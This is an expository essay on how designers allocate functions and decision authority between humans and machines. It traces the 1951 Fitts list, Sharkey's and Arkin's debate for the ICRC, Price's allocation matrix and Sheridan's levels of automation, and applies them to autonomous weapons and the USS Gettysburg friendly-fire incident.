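# Dividing control between humans and machines by comparing their abilities

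## Functions, decision authority and the steps of a military decision

In system design, function allocation means deciding which parts of a job people do, which parts machines do, and which parts they share. Engineers and psychologists have worked on it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly for cockpits, control rooms and weapons. From 1951, many of them relied on lists of what people and machines each do better, the best known of which is the Fitts list.

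The same contrast now appears in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) presents the case for sharing control of a robot as a way to combine the human's wide awareness and judgement with the machine's speed and accuracy. One could easily infer from this that people should decide when to use force. The inference may be right, but it moves from a claim about skill to a claim about who has the right to decide, and the more skilled party may not have that right.

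### Doing the work and settling the outcome

A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, described without saying who does it. "Detect an approaching aircraft" is a function, but "the operator watches the radar screen" is not, because it specifies who does the work. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) uses "function allocation" to mean assigning functions to the user or to the system. Some functions are shared. In semi-automatic parking, for example, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver does some of the braking. Allocation can also differ between functions within a single weapon. The American Patriot air-defence system has separate settings for identification (automatic or manual) and engagement (automatic or semi-automatic).

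Decision authority is the right to decide what will be done, as distinct from the work of preparing the decision or carrying it out. Suppose an unidentified aircraft is approaching a warship. The radar detects it, and software computes its course and speed, ranks it above the other contacts, selects a missile and calculates when to launch. One officer then approves or rejects the launch, and so has all the authority even though the machine has done nearly all the work.

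In the opposite case, the crew spend the afternoon sorting friendly flights from hostile ones, drawing the boundary of the zone they defend and entering the speeds and headings that count as an attack. Then they switch the weapon to automatic. The crew have done most of the work, but when an aircraft crosses the boundary, the software triggers the launch and nobody on board takes part in that decision.

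No person made the decision about this particular aircraft, although the crew arguably decided earlier and in general terms. Governments see it roughly that second way. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) cites a principle that a UN group of government experts affirmed in 2019, under which accountability for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine, so the crew still answer for the launch. But a designer who chooses the automatic setting gives away authority over the particular case. Hornbæk and colleagues call this difficulty the "authority problem". A designer can divide the tasks by a sensible rule, such as ability or cost, and find that the human no longer has final control.

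Armed forces already divide authority and delegate it. US Air Force doctrine lists identification, commitment and engagement as separate authorities (roughly, the right to label an aircraft, to send forces against it and to open fire). The commander of an area's air defence may delegate them to regional or sector commanders. The US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) adds that, where identification is difficult, a radar control centre may be the lowest level with authority to engage. A missile crew under such a centre can have the target on its screen and the skill to hit it, but still need permission to fire.

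### From detection to assessment

An engagement involves five functions, in order: detecting an object, identifying it, deciding what to do about it, engaging it and assessing the result. A recent accident shows what each function needs.

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets in the Red Sea. The cruiser's strike group was under attack that night from drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. The Navy released its investigation a year later, and *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) and an article by the defence news site TWZ describe it in detail.

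Detection requires a working sensor that covers the right part of the sky and software that joins successive radar echoes into one track. People do little of this directly, but their choices about the equipment matter. According to TWZ, the Gettysburg's helicopter was landing that night, so the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

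Identifying a detected object is harder. The military calls this combat identification, which US Air Force doctrine defines as describing the object accurately enough to support a decision to engage. The crew must establish whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of craft it is, and then what it intends to do. Electronic methods are the quickest and most reliable, above all an "identification friend or foe" system, which sends out a coded question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The doctrine also warns against routing all identification data through a single point. On the Gettysburg, the identification system had been failing on and off for weeks, and the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had dropped out for about three hours that evening. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was down. A friendly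 jet that does not answer looks much like an enemy to a crew who trust such a system. The two Super Hornets were tagged "unknown", and the crew mistook the first for a Houthi anti-ship missile.

A crew can also misidentify the type of aircraft and then infer its intention from that mistake. In 1988, sailors on another American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, thought an F-14 fighter was descending to attack them. The aircraft was an Iranian airliner, and everyone on board died when the ship shot it down, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), a reporting project on military life.

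A decision requires a picture of the situation and someone with the authority to act on it. That person works within rules of engagement, the directives that set when, and within what limits, forces may open fire or keep firing. They must also weigh the harm that could come from waiting, which may be a hit on the ship, against the harm that could come from a mistake. Exercising authority also takes time, and faster machines do not necessarily shorten it. In a passage on the war in Afghanistan that US Air Force doctrine reprints, the historian Benjamin Lambeth describes how new technology cut the time from sensor to weapon from hours to minutes in some cases. Meanwhile, approval by higher headquarters grew slower, and some fast-moving targets got away.

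Engaging a target requires a weapon in range, guidance to the target and, ideally, a way to call off the attack. Machines do most of this once someone has given the order. The crew of the second Super Hornet saw the missile correct its course towards them, lit their afterburners and felt the jet shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind.

Assessing means finding out whether the shot hit and whether the target was what the crew thought it was. It requires new evidence and someone ready to act on it if it contradicts the earlier label. Such evidence came almost at once. Air Force Times reports that the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that had been labeled a cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

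The investigators held the Gettysburg's commanding officer responsible and found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited his options. He had the authority to decide throughout, but the functions that came before the decision, some of them assigned to machines, had not been performed well.

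### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation describe a person's place in such a sequence in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, processes and acts. The easiest way to tell the three common phrases apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

With a human in the loop, the machine proposes a target and does not act until a person approves. The person can take as long as the situation allows, but an incoming missile may leave very little time.

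With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead while a person watches and can stop it. The person can intervene only between the machine's selection of a target and the launch, or until impact if the weapon can still turn away. With a human out of the loop, the machine goes ahead and the person cannot stop it in time, so people can exercise control only before they switch it on.

Scales of automation divide the machine's share of control into finer steps and contain the same breaks. At level 5 of the ten-level scale that Hornbæk and colleagues reproduce, the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a set time to veto the action, at level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

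The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is less firm than the terms suggest. According to the ICRC, a supervisor on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a physical control or communication link through which to do it. A supervisor who lacks any of these is in practice out of the loop, even if formally on it. The ICRC notes that people supervising air-defence systems have failed to switch them off in time to stop them shooting down friendly aircraft. A veto that took five minutes, the delay in the Gettysburg case, would be useless against a missile that reaches its target well before then. The Gettysburg's captain was in the loop and the decision was his, so "in the loop" describes a person's role and gives little indication of how well anyone can perform it.

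Both supervised arrangements are common. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50, software recognised targets and a person then decided whether to attack. Another 49, mostly defences against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft, could select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC reported in 2019 that a human operator supervised in real time almost all the autonomous weapons then in use. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but they show that the automatic setting was not new even then.

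### Three kinds of machine

"Machine" has meant different things at different dates, and a comparison with human ability depends on which one the writer had in mind.

The oldest kind is programmed automation. Engineers write the rules in advance, in the form "if x happens, do y". Many air-defence systems work this way. The sensors detect an object, and the software triggers the weapon if the object's speed and path fall within set limits. The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer with access to the code can trace why. The consequences can still be unpredictable. The ICRC gives the example of a landmine, which follows a simple rule, to detonate above a certain weight. It may work every time, but whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it.

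In deep learning, developers train a neural network on examples instead of writing the rule themselves. The network is a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, and developers adjust the numbers until its outputs fit the examples. To build a network that recognises aircraft, they might use thousands of labelled pictures. The network can pick up patterns that no engineer could have put into words, but it gives a label without a reason, and testers can check only a sample of the cases it may encounter.

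Large language models also use deep learning. Developers train them on vast quantities of text to predict how a passage continues, then train them further to follow instructions. An aircraft-recognition network returns one of the labels its developers gave it, whereas a language model gives open-ended answers to requests in ordinary language. The same model can therefore summarise an intelligence report, draft an order or argue for and against a course of action, even though nobody built it for those tasks.

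The older lists of human and machine abilities compared people with programmed machines, which could do only what an engineer had foreseen. Those lists credit people with recognising patterns and coping with the unexpected. Only evidence can show whether people are still better at these things than the two newer kinds of machine.

Learned systems also have their own weakness, distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the cases it handles in use. For instance, a network trained on pictures of aircraft in clear desert skies may misidentify the same aircraft in snow.

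### The legal duties in an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three main duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that minimize incidental harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the likely harm disproportionate.

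Boulanin and colleagues stress that these duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, never on the weapon. When the duties begin to apply is less settled. On one reading, an attack starts when an autonomous weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it starts when a person activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits its target profile is in danger, whether or not the weapon has detected it. If they are right, a commander who activates such a weapon launches an attack before anyone has seen the target. Any verification people can do must then come largely before activation, and they can fulfil the duty to call off the attack only if someone can still reach the weapon in time.

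## Lists that compare human and machine abilities

The Fitts list comes from a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine other researchers. The report summarised what psychologists then knew about human performance for people planning future control systems. The researchers wanted "a general answer to the problem of dividing responsibility between men and machines", and as a step towards one they drew up eleven statements, each describing something that humans or machines did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the statements, which are paraphrased below.

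| Ability | Better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | People |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | People |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | People |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | People |
| Reasoning inductively | People |
| Exercising judgement | People |
| Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Machines |
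| Doing repetitive, routine work | Machines |
| Holding information briefly and then erasing all of it | Machines |
| Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Machines |
| Doing many different things at once | Machines |

Inductive reasoning goes from particular cases to a general conclusion, as when a controller notices that flights from one airport tend to run late in the evening. Deductive reasoning works out what follows from facts already given, such as when two aircraft on known courses will meet. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that computers were already faster and more accurate than human brains at deduction, but that nobody had managed to build a machine that could reason inductively. Some of the other entries look odd now, especially the one on long-term memory, but there were few computers when the report was written in 1951.

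Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate every function that a machine performs better and leave the rest to the operator, a rule called comparison allocation. A designer who applied it to an air-defence engagement in 1951 would have had people spot the faint echo on the radar screen, identify it and decide whether to fire, while machines calculated the intercept and moved the guns.

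The rule gives people every function that machines do not do better, including those that neither does well. De Winter and Dodou record this among many criticisms of the list. Other criticisms are that it leaves out fatigue, motivation, cost and differences between individuals, and that it assigns each function permanently, though the sensible choice may change from minute to minute.

The 1951 report is more cautious than the literal rule. It says that people or machines "appear to surpass" each other, limits both halves of the list to "present-day machines", and adds that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". It also says that technical feasibility, cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter, and it expresses doubt that people could reliably monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one failed. It does not say that the better performer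 should have the final decision. Its phrase "dividing responsibility" could cover both doing a job and answering for it, but all eleven statements in the list are about doing it.

Many later engineers dropped the caveats. Thomas Sheridan, a leading automation researcher, complained in 2000 that they had treated the list as a kind of gospel. The list acquired the nickname MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at") in 1970. A 1997 review cited by de Winter and Dodou found that it was still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. More recently, *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) studied function allocation in a physical task that a human and a robot carry out together.

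### Sharkey's table for the Red Cross

In March 2014 the ICRC held a meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons, with government experts from 21 states and 13 independent specialists. One of the specialists, Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, presented a table of "the differing skills of computers and humans", reproduced in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014). He listed six strengths of computers: calculating, searching large data sets, responding quickly to control tasks, doing many repetitive tasks at once, carrying out multiple complex tasks, and sorting data. The human strengths were deliberative reasoning, perceiving patterns, thinking about one's own thinking, inductive reasoning, applying varied experience to new tasks, and "exercising meaningful judgement".

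Sharkey does not credit the 1951 report, but much of his table matches it. Both assign pattern perception, induction and judgement to people, and speed, routine work and doing several things at once to machines. His entry on applying experience to new tasks resembles the report's entry on improvising.

Sharkey left out the human advantages in detecting faint signals and in long-term memory, and the machine advantages in physical force and in storing and then erasing information. He added searching large data sets, a skill related to long-term memory, to the computer side. His change to reasoning matters more for his argument. In the 1951 list, machines had the advantage in deduction. Sharkey gives them only calculation, and he adds two human skills, deliberation and what he calls meta-cognition, the ability to examine one's own reasons before acting on them.

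Much of Sharkey's argument about targeting depends on these two additions. He argues that judging whether an attack is proportionate is partly subjective and requires an experienced commander who can deliberate and question his or her own reasons. He expects war to produce an enormous number of unforeseen situations, and thinks people would handle them better than machines would. He also thinks an enemy would soon learn to trick an autonomous weapon into striking the wrong target, and that a person in the loop could notice the system behaving strangely and step in.

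He concluded that people and computers should work together "with the human in charge of targeting decisions", and that this made better military sense and was more humane. He added that the arrangement must suit the way people actually reason. He considered the risks unacceptable at two of five possible levels of human control: the one where a person has only a limited time to veto an attack, and the one where a person has no part in it.

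Some of this depends on the technology of 2014. Sharkey reported that automatic target recognition worked only in uncluttered settings and on military objects, such as tanks in a desert or ships at sea. He also reported that methods for judging whether a target was legitimate were "not even in the pipeline". Claims like these need rechecking whenever the machines change. His worries about jamming, hacking and faulty code depend less on the table, because a weapon that recognises targets very well can still be hacked.

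Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, also compared people with machines at the same meeting, but came to a very different view. He pointed out that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. It also need not have the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit atrocities. He added that robots need not fit new information to an existing belief, as people do under stress. He linked this habit to the USS Vincennes shooting down the Iranian airliner. Arkin thought that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though "not soon and not easily", and that if they did, there could be a moral duty to use them.

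Sharkey and Arkin essentially agreed that ability matters, but they chose different abilities to compare. Arkin also compared future robots with soldiers as they behave now, whereas Sharkey mostly described the computers of 2014. If the case for human control rests on a table of skills, someone with a different or later table can argue for the opposite.

The ICRC's key points from the meeting included a shorter version of the contrast. It said that machines were "very good" at quantitative analysis, repetitive actions and sorting data, while people were better at qualitative judgement and reasoning. It noted that the key points did not necessarily reflect agreement among those present.

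### The contrast in recent military writing

British defence planners divided the work in much the same way in 2024. They assigned machines the analysis of large volumes of data, and people the uncertain decisions that call for creativity, intuition and experience. They supported this division with a 2002 passage by Robert Hoffman and colleagues that repeats several of the 1951 entries almost word for word: people improvise, judge and reason inductively, while machines respond quickly, do routine work and reason deductively. The choice of source is a little odd, because de Winter and Dodou count Hoffman and colleagues among the list's critics.

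Ryseff (2024) gives an American version in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, a commentary by an analyst at the research organisation RAND, not official doctrine. Ryseff assigns machines the tasks that involve huge quantities of data, repeated accuracy or very fast responses. People have the advantage in tasks that need context or tacit knowledge, meaning things they know but cannot write down. In his example, software can find a battalion of enemy vehicles in an image, but it will not understand why the vehicles are there or what orders their commander has probably received.

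Ryseff also makes a practical suggestion that the older lists lack. Developers often teach a machine what people already do well, because that is easiest. A system for finding roadside bombs might learn to spot the badly hidden ones, which soldiers would have noticed anyway. A system that detects far fewer bombs could be more useful if soldiers would have missed every one it finds. A designer therefore needs to know which cases people and the machine each get wrong, not just which of them is better at finding bombs overall.

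Ryseff then argues that people should remain the dominant partner because their knowledge and context add the most value, and because only people understand why they fight. The first reason depends on performance and could stop being true. To support the second, he asserts that algorithms "will never understand" which adversaries a country should defeat, but he offers little evidence for such a strong prediction. The 1951 authors were more cautious about the future, even though machines could do much less then.

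Official American policy avoids the problem, at least in its wording, because it does not depend on the belief that people judge better than machines. A 2012 Defense Department directive, which the ICRC quotes, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### Entries that have changed sides

In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked people whether the eleven statements still held sixty years later. For each statement, 249 engineering students on master's courses used an electronic voting system to say whether people surpassed machines or machines surpassed people. Another 2,948 people in 103 countries answered the same questions through a crowdsourcing website.

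The respondents thought that machines had overtaken people in detection, perception and long-term memory, which are half of the abilities the list assigns to people. De Winter and Hancock add that some of these apparent disagreements were anticipated in the 1951 report.

The survey measured opinion, not machine performance, and a respondent asked about "perception" may have had in mind anything from a smoke alarm to a face-recognition system. It also predates today's large language models. Still, it shows that by 2015 many people no longer believed a large part of the list. If those people were right, and a designer had divided work according to the 1951 statements, half of the reasons for giving humans their share would no longer hold.

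*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) includes the same kind of list for science. It surveys systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their conclusions. King considers AI comparatively strong at searching large sets of hypotheses, running procedures consistently, combining information from different disciplines and working without fatigue. He also counts recognizing patterns in data with many variables as an AI strength, though the 1951 and 2014 comparisons counted pattern perception as a human one. He considers people still comparatively strong at choosing important questions, noticing when a problem is framed wrongly, improvising in unfamiliar settings and using unwritten laboratory know-how.

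King calls these "present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries". He wants scientists to assign tasks according to demonstrated competence, the information each party has, the risk and who is accountable. This is much closer to the caveats of 1951 than to the literal rule. But one of the human strengths he lists, "accepting responsibility for consequences", is unlike the rest. A laboratory could test whether a person or a program chooses better experiments, but not which is better at being responsible, because that depends on whom other people are entitled to hold to account.

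A recent study bears on induction, one of the abilities on such lists that can be measured. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, compared 25 language models with 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students. Each model and person had to predict which characteristics would best indicate whether an academic paper discussed racial or gender inequality, propose a theory to explain the pattern, and revise it after seeing the results. The models averaged 0.400 and the people 0.128 at predicting which pairs of characteristics would matter together for racial inequality, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no better than chance. Both did little better than chance for gender inequality.

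The models also revised their theories more readily in response to new evidence. People had more varied ideas, which helped when Li and colleagues pooled the predictions. The combined human forecast for single characteristics and racial inequality scored 0.584, against 0.475 for the combined models. The study covered one task in one field, and the correct answers were statistical associations that a computer had extracted from the papers. Even so, it would be hard to keep "reasons inductively" on a list as a simple human advantage. A fair entry would have to specify the task and whether the comparison was between individuals or groups.

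### Jordan's objection

In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing humans and machines at all, though he accepted that the facts in the existing versions of the list were correct. Updating the list every few years would deal with outdated entries but not with his objection. De Winter and Dodou quote and discuss his reasoning.

To compare a person with a machine, a designer must describe what both do in the same terms, such as speed, accuracy or the range of signals they can handle, and these are terms for describing machines. A description of the person's work that is precise enough for comparison is also a specification, and engineers can generally build something that meets it more efficiently. So to the extent that a person is comparable to a machine, Jordan wrote, "we do not really need him any more". Taken to its conclusion, the method leads designers to remove people from the system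 altogether. The psychologist James Reason gave a short version of the argument in 1987, saying that a machine should do any task someone can describe exactly, and that the remaining tasks fall to the "ill-defined flexibility" of a human being.

To find out whether its officers judge the intentions of approaching aircraft better than software does, a navy must first decide how to measure good judgement, perhaps by the share of past encounters that each classifies correctly. Engineers can then try to build software that beats the officers' score. Without such a measure, the navy cannot make the comparison, and "judgement" on the list refers only to the part of the job that nobody has managed to specify.

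Fitts had seen the problem in a 1962 article, a year before Jordan published. He wrote that if researchers understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it and should be able to build a device or write a program that performs it at least as well. He said engineers' failure to match a person "simply indicates our ignorance" about psychology. He also said that he had fallen into the trap of making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

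The weak point in the argument is the step from specifying a task to building a machine that does it. Engineers can know exactly how to measure success without knowing how to achieve it. For this step, Fitts relied on an understanding of how people do the task, but in 1962 that understanding was missing for most of the abilities listed as human strengths.

Deep learning has narrowed the gap, because developers with enough examples and a way to score the answers no longer need to know how a person recognises an aircraft. Jordan's conclusion therefore seems more plausible for such tasks now than when he wrote. It is less plausible where people disagree about how to score the answers. For example, two competent commanders may differ over whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and it is unclear which answers developers would treat as correct when training a system.

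### The list as a theory of what gets automated

De Winter and Dodou think critics have judged the list by the wrong standard. They treat it as a scientific theory meant to explain and predict which functions designers automate, not as a procedure for designing a particular system. On this view, the list can leave out a great deal, as any theory does, if it gets the main pattern right: people automate a function when machines do it better, and otherwise do not.

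They judge the list by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for models: whether its assumptions are plausible, its explanation fits what is known, people can understand it, it is simple, it describes existing cases, and it extends to new ones. For existing cases, they point to aviation, robotics and driving, where machines mostly collect data and run the automatic controls while operators diagnose, plan and decide. They also cite a finding by Sheridan and William Verplank that designers automate the most routine and predictable tasks first.

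Jordan and many later writers wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary. Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further and advised designers to stop asking "who does what", because automating one part of a job changes the human part in ways nobody planned. De Winter and Dodou accept that such work draws attention to things a designer should consider. But they fairly object that designers cannot use it to decide whether to automate a given function, and that it is hard to see what evidence could prove it wrong.

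De Winter and Dodou reply to Jordan that the paradox is fallacious. The 1951 report did not describe people purely as machines, since the human side of its list contains abilities that, in their view, nobody can describe mechanically. The report's foreword also warned against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour.

This reply answers the charge that the list reduces people to machines, but it is weaker against the worry that the list of human strengths will keep shrinking. De Winter and Dodou themselves note that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning into computers by 2011, and that machines could beat people at some face recognition and lip-reading. These are versions of abilities that were supposed to resist mechanical description. Fitts's 1962 remarks also count against the reply, because he thought any such resistance reflected gaps in psychologists' knowledge.

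The theory is compatible with Jordan's conclusion. If designers automate whatever machines do better, and machines keep improving, people will keep losing functions. De Winter and Dodou would not see this as a problem for the theory, and they expect the list to lose some of its eleven statements as machines improve. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to base human control of weapons on the abilities the list credits to humans.

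They also make a slip in stating the regularity when they write that if the machine surpasses the human, "the function must be automated". A theory of what designers do can support the claim that designers usually will automate it. Whether they should is a separate question, and for a decision to attack, the answer depends on more than performance. Many of the weapons in the Stockholm institute's survey recognised targets but left the decision to attack to a person. Perhaps the designers thought people were better at that decision, but they may also have been following the law or giving commanders the control they wanted. The eleven statements include neither legal requirements nor commanders' wishes.

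## Turning a comparison into a division of authority

Designers need a rule for turning a list of abilities into an allocation of work, and different rules can produce different allocations from the same list. Inagaki (稲垣, 2018), in *機能配分* ("Function allocation"), describes three rules that designers have used.

### Leftovers, cost and comparison

Under leftover allocation, designers automate everything they can and give people the rest. Inagaki points out that the rest is often difficult, because designers have already automated the easy tasks. In air defence, software might track and label all the ordinary contacts and leave the crew with those whose signals conflict. The rule doesn't require designers to check whether the crew can handle such cases well.

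Economic allocation assigns tasks to minimise the cost of building and running the system. If paying a person to do a task is cheaper than automating it, a person does it, however monotonous. Inagaki compares the result to Charlie Chaplin tightening bolts on the conveyor belt in *Modern Times*. Because cost is the only criterion, a person can end up with a set of unrelated tasks and wrongly assume that the machine is handling one of them.

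Comparison allocation, the literal reading of the Fitts list, gives each function to whichever party performs it better. Inagaki thinks it takes more account of people than the other two rules do, but it ignores how much work one person can do, and improving the list would not fix that. Suppose people are better than machines at each of ten tasks. An operator can easily do one of them and can probably manage two, but as the number grows, the operator runs out of time and some tasks go undone. It is then better to give the tenth task to a machine that does it badly than to an expert who never gets to it. Fatigue has a similar effect over a long shift.

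Under all three rules the roles stay fixed. Inagaki proposes asking who does what *and when*, so that a task can move between person and machine. This helps with overload, but someone or something must then decide when a task moves. If software takes over identification whenever the crew have too many contacts, the crew lose part of their control in the busiest minutes of the fight, when they may most want it. Some developers go further and train a model to choose which cases to pass to a person, a technique called learning to defer.

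### Price's matrix and the nuclear control room

Comparison allocation also gives poor guidance when the human and the machine both perform a function well, or when neither does. The American human-factors researcher H. E. Price offered a method for these cases. Later writers usually cite a 1985 article for it, but he and his colleagues had already worked out its main elements in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983). They wrote it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which wanted a way to decide what control-room operators should do and what to automate.

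Some researchers objected to the assumption that a machine must be good at whatever people do badly. People and machines can both sort objects by size very well at low speed, and neither is well suited to weighing many values against one another. Designers should therefore estimate separately how well a person and a machine would perform each function. The two estimates place the function in a region of a matrix.

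| Expected performance | What the designers do |
|---|---|
| Only the machine is acceptable | Give the function to the machine |
| Only the person is acceptable | Give the function to the person |
| Both are acceptable and one is much better | Choose the better one, unless something else overrides this |
| Both are acceptable and there is little between them | Decide by cost, workers' preferences or experience with proven designs |
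| Neither is acceptable | Redesign the function, or include it only as a last resort |

The last row matters most for weapons. Suppose neither a crew nor its software can reliably tell fighters from civilians in a crowded street at night. Allocating by comparison would give the decision to whichever made slightly fewer mistakes. Designers using the matrix would first try to change the task, perhaps by adding another sensor or allowing more time, and might conclude that nobody should attack under those conditions.

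Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on the matrix because each estimate combines many things that nobody can measure well, especially for a plant that does not exist yet. They wanted a panel of engineers, human-factors specialists and experienced operators to make the estimates. By their count, the panel would face several hundred decisions in each round of design, so they allowed the team leader to impose an answer when the panel could not agree. They also accepted that cost, law or workers' preferences could override the matrix.

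The matrix is part of a longer procedure, which Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, set out in brief:

1. Identify what a machine must do because regulations require it, the surroundings are too dangerous for people, or the response must be faster than a person can manage.
2. Identify what a person must do, such as developing strategies, detecting patterns and trends, or giving meaning or value to events.
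3. Check that these choices are technically and economically feasible, and allocate the remaining functions to whichever party suits them best.
4. Test the human share against what is known of people's capacities and against the reliability the system needs.
5. Ask whether the resulting job is coherent and acceptable to the person who will do it.
6. Pass the result to the engineers, or go back and revise it.

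Price and Pulliam considered the testing their main improvement, because earlier procedures had not tested the allocations they produced. The second step, though, combines two reasons for using a person, detecting patterns and deciding what an event is worth. A better machine could remove the first reason, but it is less clear that it could remove the second, since an event's worth depends partly on whose values should count.

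Designers have to look beyond the function they are allocating, as an example from Pulliam and colleagues shows. In a nuclear plant, an automatic device keeps the coolant in part of the reactor system at a set level. A small leak begins, and the device draws on the reserves to make up the loss. The operators in the control room notice nothing until an alarm sounds, and then order more coolant from the reserves, which are already empty. The device may well hold the level better than a person, so a comparison of skill would favour it, but the operators needed to know what it was doing. Pulliam and colleagues therefore added a requirement for "cognitive support", under which designers who automate a function must give operators the relevant information and make them work with it.

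It is hard to say how much difference such methods made. Price and Pulliam had reviewed American defence projects, where regulations already required designers to allocate functions. They found no project in which designers had done this systematically for the whole system.

### Degrees of authority

A function can also be shared, and the sharing can leave a person with anything from full control to none. Before presenting their eleven statements in 1951, Fitts and colleagues described four possible roles for the human operator in future air traffic control:

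- Under fully automatic control there are no operators, and people only build and maintain the equipment.
- Under automatic control with human monitoring, people watch the machines and take over in an emergency.
- Under semi-automatic control, machines do most of the work and people regularly perform certain critical functions, such as planning and making decisions.
- Under primarily human control, people do most of the critical work with the help of better displays, computers and communications.

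They were wary of having people monitor machines and suggested that machines monitor people instead. Equipment could, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The railways already did something similar: people kept the traffic moving, and mostly automatic devices guarded against collisions. A missile launcher that locked whenever its target returned a friendly identification signal would apply the same idea to weapons, though it would not have helped on the Gettysburg, where the identification system was failing.

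Fitts and colleagues also considered how to divide decisions between pilots and ground controllers, and they based the division more on access to information than on skill. They thought people should make decisions close to where the basic information comes from. A pilot knows about the aircraft's fuel and the ice on its wings, so the pilot should decide how to fly it. Controllers can see the traffic over a wide area, so they should plan its flow. By the same reasoning, a person might keep a decision that a machine could make more accurately from its data, if the person has information the machine lacks.

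Sheridan and Verplank proposed the ten-level scale of automation in 1978. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* (Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss, 2019) reproduces a later version, which is paraphrased here.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
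| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

The person has the final decision at levels 1 to 5, but the computer's influence on it grows. An officer at level 2 sees every available response to an approaching aircraft. At level 4 the same officer sees only one and has to work out the others unaided. The officer has the same formal authority at both levels, but disagreeing with the computer is harder at level 4. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the person learns about an action that the computer has already chosen. The scale also omits the arrangement that Fitts and colleagues preferred, in which the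 person acts and the machine can veto.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the scale separately to four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. As Mackeprang and colleagues describe the method, designers choose a possible level for each stage and consider how well people would perform with it, along with factors such as reliability, safety and running costs. They repeat this until they have upper and lower limits on automation.

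A missile battery might run at level 10 when it collects radar echoes, level 7 when it labels them, level 5 when it decides whether to fire, and level 10 when it guides the missile. Calling the whole battery "level 5" because an officer approves each launch would hide the fact that the officer's approval is based on a label the software chose.

### Allocation by uncertainty

The levels describe ways to divide authority, but a designer still has to choose among them. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, bases the choice on how much thought a task needs and how uncertain the situation is. She starts with the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's three categories of behaviour, which are skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based, and adds expertise as a fourth. Most of her examples come from flying.

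Skill-based work, such as holding an aircraft's heading, height and speed, is practised and nearly automatic. It consists of measuring the gap between the actual and intended state and correcting it, which control engineers build machines to do. People find it hard to concentrate for more than 20 or 30 minutes and take about half a second to react physically. Machines, by contrast, can be almost too consistent. Driverless mining trucks follow the same line so exactly that they wear ruts in the road, and their programmers have had to add some variation.

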